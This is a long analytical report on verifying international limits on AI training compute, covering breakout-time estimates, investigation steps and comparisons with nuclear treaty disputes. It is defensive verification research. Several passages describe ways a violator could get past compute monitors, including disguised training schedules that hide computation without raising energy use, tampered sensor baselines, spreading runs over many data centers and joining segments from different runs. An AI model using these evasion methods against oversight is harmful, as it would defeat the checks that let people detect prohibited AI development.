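At Colossus 2, a run could pass every limit except the highest within a working day. No investigation is that fast, so inspectors could not catch a run before it crossed the lower limits. Those limits are useful because they are well below the scale at which models would become dangerous. Scher and colleagues chose 10²⁴ because they do not expect models of that size to be dangerous with current algorithms and wanted a buffer against better ones. If dangerous models began at 10²⁶, a cluster of 100,000 chips would cross the 10²⁴ limit after seven hours but would need another four weeks to reach 10²⁶.

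A cap on speed does more to slow a violator than a cap on total operations. Koopmanschap and Barten report that *A Narrow Path* would also ban processing speeds above 10¹⁹ operations a second. A cluster running at that limit would need just over three years to perform 10²⁷ operations. The MIRI draft similarly limits clusters outside monitored facilities to the capacity of 16 H100s. By MIRI's own figures, a cluster of that size would need two years to reach 10²⁴ operations. The draft sets no such limit for large monitored data centers, so it relies on inspectors and sensors there.

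### What shortens the time

Doubling the number of chips halves the length of a run if the network is fast enough. A gigawatt-scale data center takes about two years to build, so a state that decided to cheat would mostly rely on the chips it already had. That stock is growing quickly. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter doubles every nine months, and it expects Meta's Hyperion data center to have the capacity of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028. Run C would take 39 days there instead of 145.

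A hidden cluster would probably be much smaller. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can find most facilities with 10,000 or more H100s if nobody tries to hide them, but that hidden facilities with 10,000 to 100,000 cannot be ruled out if a state works to conceal them. With 100,000 H100s, a state could complete run B in a month and run C in four years. MIRI's *Summary* of verification methods warns that a violator could also spread one run over many small data centers. The slower connections between them would reduce the share of the chips' peak speed that the run achieves. If that share fell from 40% to 10%, run B would take 116 days, which is still practical.

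Better algorithms shorten a run by reducing the operations it needs. Historically, that number has fallen about threefold a year. At that rate, a model that takes run B's cluster 29 days to train today would take it 10 days after one year and about 3 days after two. Epoch AI's range for the rate is twofold to sixfold a year. Progress is also uneven. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that one invention, the transformer design behind current language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress.

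*>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), by the AI company Magic, suggests that differences between developers can be larger still. Magic reports that it matched the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading open Chinese model, with about one fiftieth of the operations. It compared how well the models predicted text they had not seen, which is a narrower test than what they can do after further training. The run took roughly 1.5 × 10²³ operations, about half as many as GPT-3, and Run A's cluster could finish it in 11 hours. It would also be well below the threshold for MIRI's ban, so a state could train such a model lawfully if the inspectors approved the run and the technique.

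The third way to save time is to start with work already done. If a state interrupts run C when it is 90% complete and later resumes from the last checkpoint, it needs only 14.5 more days on the same cluster. It could also download an open-weight model, one whose weights are available to anyone, and train it further. An October 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts the best open-weight model six to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber capabilities. A violator who starts from that model avoids most of the initial training.

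The proposals count this earlier work differently. The MIRI draft starts a new count when an older model is trained further, but with a tighter cap of 10²³, which Run A's cluster would reach in seven hours. Aguirre's accounting rules in Keep the Future Human include the computation behind the existing model and any used to prepare data, so a developer cannot reset the count by starting from somebody else's model. Aguirre's method measures the total computation behind a model more accurately, but investigators would have to reconstruct the model's history, while under the MIRI rule they only have to measure the computation used after the download.

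All these calculations leave out preparation, which can take longer than the run. Epoch AI found that final training runs accounted for only 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on computation for research and development, 12.3% of Z.ai's and 22.6% of MiniMax's. If run B required preparation in similar proportions, a state using the same 100,000 chips would need four to ten months instead of 29 days. This estimate is probably too high, since those budgets also paid for other projects.

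A state could do much of this work before breaking any rule, but full rehearsals are harder to keep within the rules. According to Wallstreetcn's *18个月前整个OpenAI的算力，如今只够训练一次*, a news item from July 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that the checks before a large training run now use as much computation as training a whole model did 18 months earlier. Checks on that scale would violate MIRI's ban.

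### Where breakout ends

Breakout time ends when the state has the prohibited result, but people disagree about what that result is. Run C would pass MIRI's approval threshold after 25 seconds, MIRI's ban threshold after 42 minutes and Aguirre's ban threshold after 29 days, and it would finish after 145 days. Its breakout time could be any of these, depending on the end point. The other two possible end points, a dangerous capability and a decisive lead, have no date.

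A legal limit is the easiest end point to use because both sides have agreed on the number. But a model just above a cautious limit may be harmless, and other states would not risk war over it. The end of the run is closer to what they fear, since the state running it then has a model it can copy and hide, though the model may need weeks of further training before it is of much use.

Most advocates of an agreement want to prevent dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or carrying out AI research without people. Scher and colleagues concede that nobody knows how much training would produce such a capability. It might appear halfway through run C, only after later training, or not at all. Investigators could not predict when it would appear, and might not recognize it until they had tested the model.

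It is even harder to estimate when a violator would gain a decisive lead, because that depends on other states as well as on the violator. The MIRI draft comes close to this view when it describes breakout as an attempt to create superintelligence before anyone else can stop it. Under that definition, the same run could count as a breakout if the opposing coalition responds slowly but not if it responds quickly. The estimate also depends on how long rivals would need to catch up.

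The draft avoids part of the problem by creating a legal presumption that unauthorized development beyond the limits is aimed at superintelligence. Investigators then need to establish only what the chips did, not what the state intended or what the model can do. This should speed up a finding, but it is harsh on a state that exceeds a limit through an error in its own accounting.

The end of the run is the best of these end points for comparing breakout time with investigation time, because it can be calculated and marks roughly when intervention can no longer undo the result. Anyone using it should subtract some time to account for early checkpoints.

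With that end point, breakout on existing hardware takes days to months, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge the objection that this may be too short. They write that a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild if governments dismantled today's AI chips and the factories that make them. Their proposal still keeps the chips, to preserve the use of existing models, and they trust that strong verification and the will to enforce the agreement would be enough.

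### A target of two to three years

A proposal from September 2026 starts with a breakout time rather than a limit, as the negotiators of the 2015 Iran deal did, and derives the limit from it. AI developers could go only as far as a level from which a skilled and well-funded team would still need at least two to three years to build AI that can improve itself with no human help or enable attacks with biological weapons.

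The main argument is that a harmless model can still help developers build the next one sooner. Developers already use their models to write code, improve training and test ideas, so each advance speeds up the one after it. Going from 80% to 100% of the way to a dangerous model would then take less time than going from 60% to 80%. A pause at 80% might look safe but leave a violator so close to a dangerous model that nobody could detect and stop the attempt in time. Uranium differs because a stockpile of it does not make centrifuges run faster.

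The author sets the target at three years to have at least one year in practice, because governments and international bodies are slow and many organizations hold their top-level meetings only once a year. Forecasts of AI progress are so uncertain that a one-year target could turn out to provide only four months.

The author believes that self-improving AI is only one to two years away at the current pace, so the best existing models are already past the permitted level. The author therefore proposes deleting the weights of at least OpenAI's GPT-6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5.1. A tighter limit on chips could replace some of the deletions, since a state with a more capable model but half as many chips might need about as long to break out. If someone leaked a better algorithm, the supervising authority would lower the permitted level again.

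The weak point of this reasoning is that every number in it is a judgment. Inspectors can weigh uranium and count centrifuges, but they have no instrument for measuring how far a model is from self-improvement. The proposal calls its one-year minimum somewhat arbitrary and its list of models to delete a gut instinct. Even on its own figures, deletion would not be enough, because a violator could start again from the best open-weight models, which the proposal puts six to eight months behind the leaders. Adding that to one or two years gives a breakout time of roughly one and a half to two and a half years, so limits on chips would have to provide the rest.

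Those limits would be uncertain because nobody knows whether training a dangerous model takes closer to 10²⁶ or 10²⁷ operations. According to the run-time formula, a run of 10²⁶ operations would last at least two years only if the state had no more than about 4,000 of the example chips available. For 10²⁷ operations, the limit is about 40,000 chips. Each year of algorithmic progress at the historical rate would cut either limit by two thirds.

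The MIRI draft lets the head of its technical body immediately change the training thresholds and the size at which clusters are monitored if waiting would be a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless the United States and China both approve it, so either country could end a stricter limit on its own clusters by withholding approval.

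## The technical steps from alarm to finding

Nobody has yet investigated a real alarm under an international AI agreement, so any estimate of how long it would take must rely on laboratory tests, arithmetic and guesses about logistics. In a hypothetical case, the operator of a 100,000-chip cluster has declared 29 days of permitted work totaling 10²⁶ operations, the same size as run B. Near the end of that period, a hardware alarm suggests that some of the chips have been doing undeclared work. Investigators must determine whether the operator hid a prohibited run among the declared work.

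The table assumes a well-prepared inquiry, with sealed records, a cluster that both sides trust and inspectors already at the site. Several of the steps can run at the same time.

| Step | What investigators need | What they get | Time | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule out a device fault | The sensor, its baseline and a spare | A confirmed or withdrawn alarm | Minutes to a day | Sensor's response measured on one GPU; the rest estimated |
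| Preserve logs and checkpoints | Access to the operator's storage | Copies that nobody can alter | 1–2 days | Calculated |
| Obtain the operator's account | Job logs and staff to explain them | A list of what each chip did | 1–7 days | Estimated |
| Compare it with power and network records | The account and the meters' data | Contradictions, or a limit on hidden work | 1–3 days | Estimated |
| Re-run samples | Checkpoints, code and training data | Matches and mismatches | 3–29 days | Calculated |
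| Inspect the site | Entry and an equipment list | A chip count and any unexplained equipment | Hours to 2 weeks | Calculated from an assumed pace |
| Examine suspect chips | Chips taken from the cluster | Signs of tampering, if any | Weeks to months | Estimated |

### Checking the sensor and saving the evidence

Investigators can test a suspect sensor on work they already understand. If it raises an alarm during permitted work, the original alarm may well have been false. A likely cause is a baseline that covers too little normal work. When Kimpson built a baseline from about four minutes of one session, it flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days.

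The sensor must also react to known training. Kimpson's working monitor flagged every five-second window of undisguised training, while one with a faulty baseline flagged 0.17% of them, so a few minutes of training would distinguish the two. Subtler tampering is harder to find. Adding 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings that set the alarm threshold hid one disguised run, but the monitor still caught more than 99.6% of undisguised training. Investigators therefore need to test the sensor with the kind of disguise they suspect.

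Even a confirmed alarm may have an innocent cause. The same monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time during undeclared work unrelated to AI, and it also flagged training that discarded every update and so produced no model.

Investigators cannot wait for these tests before saving the evidence, because the operator could delete files in the meantime, and developers routinely delete old checkpoints to save space. They need the job logs, the checkpoints, the code and the order of the training data. If the operator saved a model with a trillion weights every hour for a month, there would be about 700 checkpoints, and the weights alone would take up 1,400 terabytes. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) gives 100 gigabits a second as a typical speed for a link at the edge of a data center. Copying the weights over one such link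 would take about 31 hours. If the operator refuses to let copies leave the building, inspectors can lock the storage and put a camera on it, which takes hours but leaves the evidence in the accused state's hands.

### Testing the operator's account

The operator next has to explain what the chips were doing. Dean and Larsen propose a log for AI companies that would make this easier. Each entry gives the type of work, the user, the chips and hours, the model and the data. One example entry is for a research job that used 96,000 GPU-hours, and it lists the job's training program and dataset. The operator could answer within a day using such a log. Otherwise, engineers would have to reconstruct weeks of work from scattered files, and the state's lawyers would want to read the result first.

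The account has to cover the cluster's whole capacity, which over 29 days is about 69 million chip-hours. A hidden run of 10²⁴ operations, the MIRI draft's limit, would need 1% of that. Dean and Larsen concede that a determined cheater could defeat their basic log. They argue that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%, which in this example would still leave room for six such runs.

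Power records can contradict a claim that the chips were idle, but they are less useful for measuring how much work the chips did, because the energy used per operation depends on the number format and even on the values being multiplied. Kimpson and colleagues devised a schedule that hid computation equal to at least 41% of the machine's capacity without raising its total energy use above what honest work could explain. Their tightest limit on hidden computation is 5.9% of capacity, measured at the chips' peak speed. Even if that limit held for this cluster, it would allow about 1.5 × 10²⁵ hidden operations.

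Only one disguise often escaped the facility power detector of Kimpson and colleagues, and it requires the operator to vary the amount of work in each training step. In small-scale tests, this raised the computation needed to reach the same result by 93% to 267%. On the same chips, a run disguised this way would take roughly two to four times as long, which would give investigators more time.

Network records provide separate evidence, because chips that train a model together exchange huge amounts of data, whereas a cluster that answers queries mostly sends out text. Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting the connections between groups of chips in advance, so that the groups can still serve users but cannot train efficiently together. Cankaya and colleagues would instead put a recording device on every cable between the cluster and the outside world. This would make it hard for the operator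 to get the finished model out unnoticed, but it would not detect a secret run directly. Recording the training itself would require more devices on the cables inside the cluster. If the traffic is encrypted and the operator has not kept the keys, the comparison can stall.

### Re-running samples of the work

The most direct test of the account is to repeat some of the declared work. Investigators choose a segment of the job at random, and the operator supplies the code, the data and the checkpoint from the start of that segment. A cluster that both sides trust then repeats the computation, and the investigators compare the result with the operator's next checkpoint.

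Investigators cannot repeat the whole training run, because a trusted cluster of 1,000 chips, a hundredth the size of the accused one, would need almost eight years. Repeating 1% of the run would take about 29 days, and 0.1% about 2.9 days.

Fortunately, a small sample can reveal a lot. If a fraction *p* of the segments is falsely reported and investigators check *k* of them at random, the probability of finding at least one false segment is

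1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If 5% of segments are false, 60 checks have a 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%, chance of finding at least one. But 5% of this job is 5 × 10²⁴ operations, and a cheater who needs only 10²⁴ has to falsify just 1%. The chance of detection with 60 checks then falls to 45%, and 300 checks are needed to bring it back to 95%. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 checks find 0.1% misreporting with 96% confidence.

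The time needed depends on the length of each segment as well as the number of checks. The table shows calculated times for the same 1,000 trusted chips.

| Length of each segment on the accused cluster | 60 checks | 300 checks | 3,200 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 1.7 hours | 8 hours | 3.7 days |
| 10 seconds | 17 hours | 3.5 days | 37 days |
| 42 seconds | 2.9 days | 15 days | 5 months |
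| 7 minutes | 29 days | 5 months | 4.3 years |

Very short segments save less time than the table suggests, because the trusted cluster must load a checkpoint before each one. Over a single 100-gigabit link, loading two terabytes takes almost three minutes, which is longer than the 100 seconds of computation needed to repeat a one-second segment.

Short segments also require the operator to save the model more often. Saving a checkpoint every 42 seconds would produce about 60,000 checkpoints over the 29 days, or 120,000 terabytes of weights. *OVIG* (2026), a method for checking training by replay, makes the interval between saved states adjustable because longer intervals reduce the evidence to store but make the check coarser. The operator could also keep every state for a few minutes and then delete it unless a random draw selected it. That would require much less storage, but the draws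 must happen while the job is running, before anyone knows whether there will be an alarm.

### What the sampling formula assumes

The formula works only if the records are complete. Checks on logged jobs won't reveal a secret job that the operator left out of the log, so investigators must first match the log against the cluster's full capacity. They must also count a missing checkpoint as a failed check, because otherwise the operator could avoid detection by discarding incriminating checkpoints.

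The selection of segments to replay must be random and must come after the operator has committed to the records. If investigators could replay only the first minute after each hourly checkpoint, a cheater would use the other 59. Neither side should control the draw. Each can seal a secret number and reveal it once both numbers are sealed, and the sum then determines the segments.

The computation must also be reproducible, which is difficult because computers round numbers, so the result depends slightly on the order of the additions. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) cites a test in which the same model received the same prompt 1,000 times and gave 80 different answers, although its settings ruled out random choice. *SciCheck* (2026) explains that two honest training runs that start from different random weights also end with different, equally valid models. But if the starting state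 and the order of the data are fixed, repeating a few training steps gives the same result except for rounding differences.

Investigators therefore have to tolerate small differences, but not differences so large that a cheater can hide in the margin. If the margin is too small, honest operators will fail. With a 1% chance of a false mismatch on each check, an innocent operator has a 45% chance of failing at least one of 60 checks. So a mismatch should lead to a second run rather than an accusation. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working paper, includes a provision for repeating the computation on several kinds of trusted machine, which would help here.

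Even if the match is perfect, the operator could have produced the record in some way other than by running the declared program. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Baker, Kulp and colleagues, treats ruling this out as a separate task from showing that the program gives the recorded result. For example, a cheater might join segments from different training runs and present them as a single run. Checking a few segments in full could easily miss the joins, so the paper recommends running tests that take little compute on every segment.

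### How re-running has performed in tests

The best measurements concern inference. An operator could declare that a cluster served a large model, secretly serve a compressed version and use the spare capacity for training. DiFR, a method tested by Karvonen and colleagues, can detect the substitution. The verifier takes a stored answer and calculates which token (a word or part of a word) the declared model should have produced at each point, given the same random seed. In honest runs, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. About 300 tokens were enough to distinguish a model compressed to 4-bit numbers from the original almost perfectly. A variant that also compares the model's internal values needed only two tokens, but it requires the provider to send a small amount of extra data.

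The basic method requires no extra computation from the operator. The verifier can process a whole answer at once, so checking an answer is often three to five times as fast as generating it. Results were weaker when the honest machines used a mix of chip types. In that test, a small change in the randomness setting was hard to tell from ordinary variation on one of the two models. Amodo is using DiFR in its one-rack pilot.

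Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, acknowledges that training is harder to check but argues that researchers should still work on it. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) presents a system for checking fine-tuning that stores fingerprints of intermediate results during training. The client later picks which layers and steps to repeat. The system checks that the stored files are the originals, then repeats the computation in a protected part of the processor. This addresses cases where a customer distrusts a cloud company. A government would have more resources to defeat the system, including physical control of the machines.

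Cryptography could eventually remove the need for a trusted cluster. A zero-knowledge proof lets the operator show that a computation was correct without revealing the data. Earlier systems were far too slow. Karvonen and colleagues cite an estimate of about 41 days for one 2,000-token answer from a model with 13 billion weights. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, a prototype for provable inference, as a possible part of a toolkit for checking compliance with limits on the pace of AI development. Pogorelec reports an overhead of 70 to 95 times in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026).

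FlashProve covers only inference. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang argue for extending such proofs to training. If proofs of training had the same overhead as FlashProve's, proving 0.1% of the example job would take 7% to 9.5% as much computation as the whole job. The accused cluster could do that in two to three days, about as long as 1,000 trusted chips would need to repeat the same 0.1%.

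### Inspecting the building and the chips

Inspectors can find things that no replay would reveal, such as undeclared chips, a cable that bypasses the monitors, or a sensor that someone has moved. At eight chips per server, the example cluster has 12,500 servers. Ten pairs of inspectors, spending five minutes on each server, would need 13 eight-hour days to check them all. If 1% of the servers had been altered, a random sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of those, and would take two and a half hours to check. Inspectors can also interview staff. The state can delay all this by holding up visas, citing safety rules or declaring part of the building off limits.

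Examining chips in a laboratory is a last resort. It might show that someone had altered a chip to deceive its monitor, but it would not recover what the chip computed weeks earlier. In a survey cited by Cankaya and colleagues, Ilhan and others found that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. A manufacturer could have hidden a malicious circuit in the design, changed the chemical treatment of the silicon or swapped a component inside the package. Laboratories may therefore spend months on a chip without reaching a firm answer, so a finding should not depend on this examination if other evidence is available.

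### Why secrecy slows each step

The accused state has good reasons to protect its data even if it is innocent. Model weights can be worth billions of dollars, and the logs may describe military work. Harack and colleagues describe the conflict between showing compliance and staying secure as the central political challenge for some AI agreements.

Protecting confidential information takes time throughout the inquiry. Detailed power readings can reveal a model's design, so the operator will want to limit who sees the sensor data. Logs contain customer queries and training methods, so someone has to remove these or the two sides have to agree on who may read them. During the replay, the trusted cluster must have no outside connections, and only the result of each comparison may leave. Both sides have to inspect the cluster's hardware and software beforehand and wipe its memory afterward. Inspectors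 at the site need escorts who know which rooms and screens they may not see. A state may also refuse to send chips abroad if they hold encryption keys.

Automation could reduce some of these delays. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes how secure processors beside the chips would turn detailed records into a simple statement, for example that no large training run took place. People from the rival state would then have less to read. One unsolved problem is that an operator could smuggle in the results of earlier computation disguised as training data.

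### Which preparations save the most time

A trusted cluster saves the most time. Based on the preparation time that Harack and colleagues expect, an inquiry that began without one would take years instead of weeks. Scher and Thiergart call this kind of infrastructure a tall order. A larger cluster would also speed up the checking. Checking 300 segments of 42 seconds each would take 15 days with 1,000 trusted chips, but a day and a half with 10,000.

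Sealed records save less time, but the parties cannot create them afterward. The operator usually calculates a hash of each file, a short code that would change if anyone altered the file. It hands over the hashes during the job and keeps the files, so the rival learns nothing until there is a reason to check. An operator who has handed over no hashes could spend the first week of an inquiry fabricating a consistent history, and investigators might never be able to disprove it. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration version of their recording device in a few months. The operator would bear most of the running cost, because it has to store everything the hashes refer to for as long as the agreement requires. The system overview adds that the records should tie each computation to a particular machine and time, which would make it harder to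 use one job to explain the activity of several chips.

Inspectors who are already at the site save the time needed for travel and entry, which is about a day if the state cooperates and much longer if it does not. They can replace a faulty sensor the same afternoon and lock the storage within an hour of the alarm, before the operator has much chance to delete anything. Stationing inspectors is also the only preparation that states could make now.

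## Treaty deadlines and how long real compliance disputes have taken

After an alarm, a finding requires technical evidence, access, answers from the accused state and a decision by a body with authority to rule. Arms control treaties set deadlines for many of these steps, some only hours long, but four major disputes over nuclear safeguards took between nine months and almost seven years to reach a finding.

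### What the treaties require

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has the most detailed timetable, set out in *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* and an annex, *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*. A state that suspects another of cheating can ask it for an explanation or demand a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to any site the accuser names. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has a similar procedure for suspected nuclear explosions, but it cannot enter into force until 44 named states have all ratified it (Chalmers and Wingo, *Enforcing the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, 2024).

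The IAEA can demand access to undeclared sites in states that have accepted an additional protocol. The Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements* describes how much notice the agency must give. The 2015 Iran deal, whose full text is in the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231 (2015)*, added its own procedure. The table compares these timetables with the one in the MIRI draft.

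| Agreement | Step | Time limit | Provision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Accused state explains itself | 10 days | Article IX.2 |
| | Executive Council may block an inspection | 12 hours | Article IX.17 |
| | Notice before inspectors arrive | At least 12 hours | Article IX.15 |
| | Access to the site | 108 hours after arrival | Annex, Part X.39 |
| | Inspection | 84 hours | Annex, Part X.57 |
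| | Final report | 30 days after the inspection | Annex, Part X.61 |
| | Ruling on compliance | None | Article IX.22–23 |
| Test-ban treaty | Accused state explains itself | 48 hours | Article IV.30 |
| | Executive Council decides on an inspection | 96 hours | Article IV.46 |
| | Inspectors arrive | 6 days after the request | Article IV.53 |
| | Inspection | 60 days, plus up to 70 more | Article IV.49 |
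| | Ruling on compliance | None | Article IV.65 |
| IAEA Additional Protocol | Notice before access | At least 24 hours, or 2 hours at a site already under inspection | Article 4.b |
| | Finding of non-compliance | None | IAEA Statute, Article XII.C |
| Iran deal | Iran answers the IAEA's concern | None | Annex I.75 |
| | Iran and the IAEA agree on access | 14 days | Annex I.78 |
| | Joint Commission advises | 7 days | Annex I.78 |
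| | Iran complies | 3 days | Annex I.78 |
| | Dispute procedure | 35 days | Paragraph 36 |
| | UN sanctions return | 30 days | Paragraph 37 |
| MIRI draft | Accused state acknowledges the concern | 36 hours | Article XI.1 |
| | Accused state explains itself | 5 days | Article XI.1 |
| | Executive Council approves an inspection | None; needs consensus | Article X.3 |
| | Access to the site | 24 hours after the Council's call | Article X.3 |
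| | Ruling on compliance | None | Article XI.3 |

The deadlines for a chemical weapons challenge inspection are short, but no state is known to have requested one in almost three decades. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Chemical Weapons Convention Bulletin* (2006), an inspection ends between 111 and 192 hours after the inspectors land, depending on the type of site and whether the two sides agree on its boundary. The longest allows 36 hours to reach the site, 72 hours to negotiate the boundary and 84 hours to inspect. With the notice period and the final report, the whole procedure takes at most 38 and a half days, plus the inspectors' travel time.

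Some of the convention's rules would not suit a data center. The inspected state may log off its computers before inspectors enter, and inspectors may not search people who leave the site or their private cars. A drive holding a model's weights would be easier to smuggle out that way than a drum of nerve agent. The MIRI draft lets officials search anyone who leaves while the inspectors are waiting for access, but searches would not stop the operator from sending a copy of the weights over the network.

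The test-ban treaty requires a faster explanation, presumably because an explosion's aftershocks and short-lived radioactive gases soon fade. Its inspections can last much longer, up to 130 days. The inspectors may have to search a large area for a test site deep underground.

The Additional Protocol requires the IAEA to give 24 hours' notice, and a state can still refuse entry when the time is up. The Iran deal, formally the JCPOA, tried to resolve refusals by setting deadlines. Iran and the agency had 14 days to agree on access. If they failed, a Joint Commission of the deal's participants had seven days to advise on a solution, by a vote of at least five of its eight members. The commission had to meet within three days of a request. Iran then had three days to carry out the solution. Critics objected that these 24 days would give Iran time to clean up a site. The wait could be even longer,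 because the 14 days began only after the IAEA had explained its concern and found Iran's answer unsatisfactory.

If Iran still refused, another participant could spend 35 days on the dispute procedure and then notify the Security Council, and the old UN sanctions would return 30 days later. Access, dispute and sanctions together would take 89 days, well within the one-year breakout time the deal was meant to ensure.

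### What happens if nobody decides

The default outcome when a political body fails to act matters more than the time limits. A chemical weapons inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the Executive Council vote to stop it within 12 hours, and neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in the vote. Under the test-ban treaty, an inspection needs at least 30 yes votes from a council of 51, so abstentions help the accused state.

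The Iran deal went furthest in removing the need for a decision, because sanctions could return without anyone ruling on whether Iran had violated it. They would return unless the Security Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted, so any of the five permanent members could restore them by vetoing that resolution.

Both kinds of deadline, those that participants can extend and those that take effect automatically, have since been tested. Britain, France and Germany opened the dispute procedure in January 2020. Its first step had a 15-day limit, which the participants extended by consensus, and the dispute was still unresolved five years later. On August 28, 2025, the three governments notified the Security Council, and the sanctions returned automatically 30 days later over Russian and Chinese objections.

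No treaty in the table sets a deadline for ruling on whether a violation took place. The test-ban treaty's technical staff collect and distribute the data but have no role in that judgment. Chalmers and Wingo emphasize that the member states must draw their own conclusions. A state may also rely on its own satellites and intelligence, but other governments may not believe it if it cannot reveal how it got the information.

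### The timetable in the MIRI draft

Scher and colleagues based their dispute procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention but cut the time allowed for an explanation from ten days to five, and they warn that even five may be too long. They set deadlines in hours and days so that states can reasonably wait for a ruling before taking what the draft calls protective actions, which range from sabotage by cyberattack to air strikes on a data center. But a state with credible evidence may act first in an emergency, and the Executive Council reviews the action afterward.

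The draft's deadlines add up to six days, five for the explanation and one for access. But it sets no deadline for the Council to approve an inspection, for the inspectors to finish, or for the Council to rule. Reaching a ruling within days, as intended, therefore depends almost entirely on the Council.

The Council starts with only two members, the United States and China, and can approve a challenge inspection only by consensus, so as written, either country could block an inspection on its own territory. The chemical and test-ban treaties deny the accused state a vote for this reason. The inspected state must also approve the inspectors, and it need not accept more than 20 challenge inspections a year unless the Council changes the limit.

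The veto matters most for suspected secret sites. At a declared cluster, monitoring would already be in place, and the draft entitles the United States and China to all the information the technical body receives. Each government could reach its own conclusion within hours of an alarm. But if they disagreed, there would be no finding, and the accuser would have to choose between waiting and acting alone.

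### Four nuclear disputes

In *Safeguards Non-Compliance and the Utility of Arbitration Under Safeguards Agreements*, Fisher and Mayhew count six states that the IAEA has reported to the Security Council for non-compliance: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Iran, Libya and Syria. The IAEA's Board of Governors, which has 35 member states, makes the findings. The table covers three of the six cases and the Board's second finding against Iran, in 2025.

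| Dispute | First suspicion | Access | Formal finding | Consequence | Suspicion to finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea's plutonium | Summer 1992 | Refused at two sites, February 1993 | April 1, 1993 | Security Council urged compliance, May 11, 1993 | About 9 months |
| Iran's enrichment program | August 14, 2002 | February 21, 2003 | September 24, 2005 | Report to Security Council, February 2006; first sanctions, December 23, 2006 | 3 years 1 month |
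| Syria's reactor | September 6, 2007 | June 23, 2008, one visit only | June 9, 2011 | Report to Security Council, which passed no resolution | 3 years 9 months |
| Iran's undeclared sites | September 27, 2018 | February 2019; two more sites in August and September 2020 | June 12, 2025 | Israeli strikes from June 13, 2025 | 6 years 8 months |

North Korea told the IAEA in May 1992 that it had separated a small amount of plutonium once, in 1990. Laboratories tested inspectors' samples and found signs of several rounds of separation over three years. The agency suspected that two undeclared sites held the missing waste. On February 9, 1993, it demanded a special inspection, its strongest form of access under the standard safeguards agreement, and North Korea refused. The agency's Board gave the country a month to comply. North Korea instead announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation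 Treaty, and the Board found it in non-compliance 51 days after the demand.

The dispute with Iran began when an opposition group revealed a secret enrichment plant at Natanz. The head of the IAEA visited the plant six months later. In November 2003, the agency reported that Iran had worked on centrifuges in secret for 18 years. The agency's Board condemned the concealment but did not formally find Iran in non-compliance for almost two more years.

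Israel bombed a building at Dair Alzour, Syria, in September 2007, before the IAEA had investigated the site. Israel had not taken its suspicions to the agency, and the United States shared its intelligence only the following April. Inspectors made their only visit to the site two months later. By then, Syria had cleared away the ruins and put up a new building. The inspectors still found uranium particles, and in May 2011 the agency concluded that the destroyed building was very likely a nuclear reactor.

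The second dispute with Iran was about past activity at sites it had never declared. In September 2018, Israel's prime minister publicly identified a warehouse in Tehran, and IAEA samples from it later showed traces of processed uranium. The dispute also extended to other sites. The IAEA Board found Iran in non-compliance on June 12, 2025, by 19 votes to 3 with 11 abstentions, and Israel began air strikes the next day.

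The Board had ruled on Iran's failure to account for material and work dating mostly from before 2004, but Israel said its strikes were against the current program, on which the Board had made no ruling. Israel had also prepared the attack long before the vote, so the strikes should not be treated as enforcement of the finding. Scher and colleagues hope that a fast procedure would persuade states to wait. In both 2007 and 2025, Israel acted without waiting for a ruling on the question it cared about, though it had little reason to expect one soon.

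### Where the time went

Disputes over access caused some of the longest delays. In January 2020, the IAEA asked to visit two sites in Iran under the Additional Protocol, which has a notice period of 24 hours. Iran let the inspectors in about seven months later. Syria allowed one visit to Dair Alzour, then refused access to that site and three others for three years. After North Korea refused a special inspection in 1993, the agency stopped using special inspections. Fisher and Mayhew attribute this to how politicized these inspections have become.

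A state can also use the delay to tamper with a site. In 2003, Iran kept inspectors from taking samples at a workshop in Tehran for several months, and by the time they could, it had been extensively renovated. The inspectors still detected enriched uranium, but a data center would hold no such residue.

Laboratory work usually took months. The samples from Syria were taken in June 2008, and the IAEA reported the uranium particles that November. Explaining a result can take longer than obtaining it. Iran said that the enriched uranium particles had arrived on second-hand equipment from abroad. To test this, the IAEA needed centrifuge parts from Pakistan for comparison, and it did not receive them until 2005. National laws can also restrict inspections. Under *22 USC 6724*, no sample from a chemical weapons inspection in the United States may go to a foreign laboratory. The same section keeps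 research data out of such inspections unless the convention requires access to it. A similar rule for AI could prevent inspectors from seeing training logs.

The accused states' replies also took up time, even when they met a deadline. In October 2021, 45 countries used the ten-day procedure of the Chemical Weapons Convention to ask Russia about the poisoning of the opposition politician Alexei Navalny. Russia answered within days, largely with questions of its own. In its second dispute with the IAEA, Iran spent years offering explanations that the agency had to check and judged not technically credible.

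The political decision took longest in the first Iranian case. The IAEA reported the main facts 453 days after the opposition group's revelation. The Board took another 684 days to make its finding and 133 more to report Iran to the Security Council. The first sanctions came 322 days after that. More than 70% of the time between exposure and sanctions passed after the agency had established that Iran broke its obligations.

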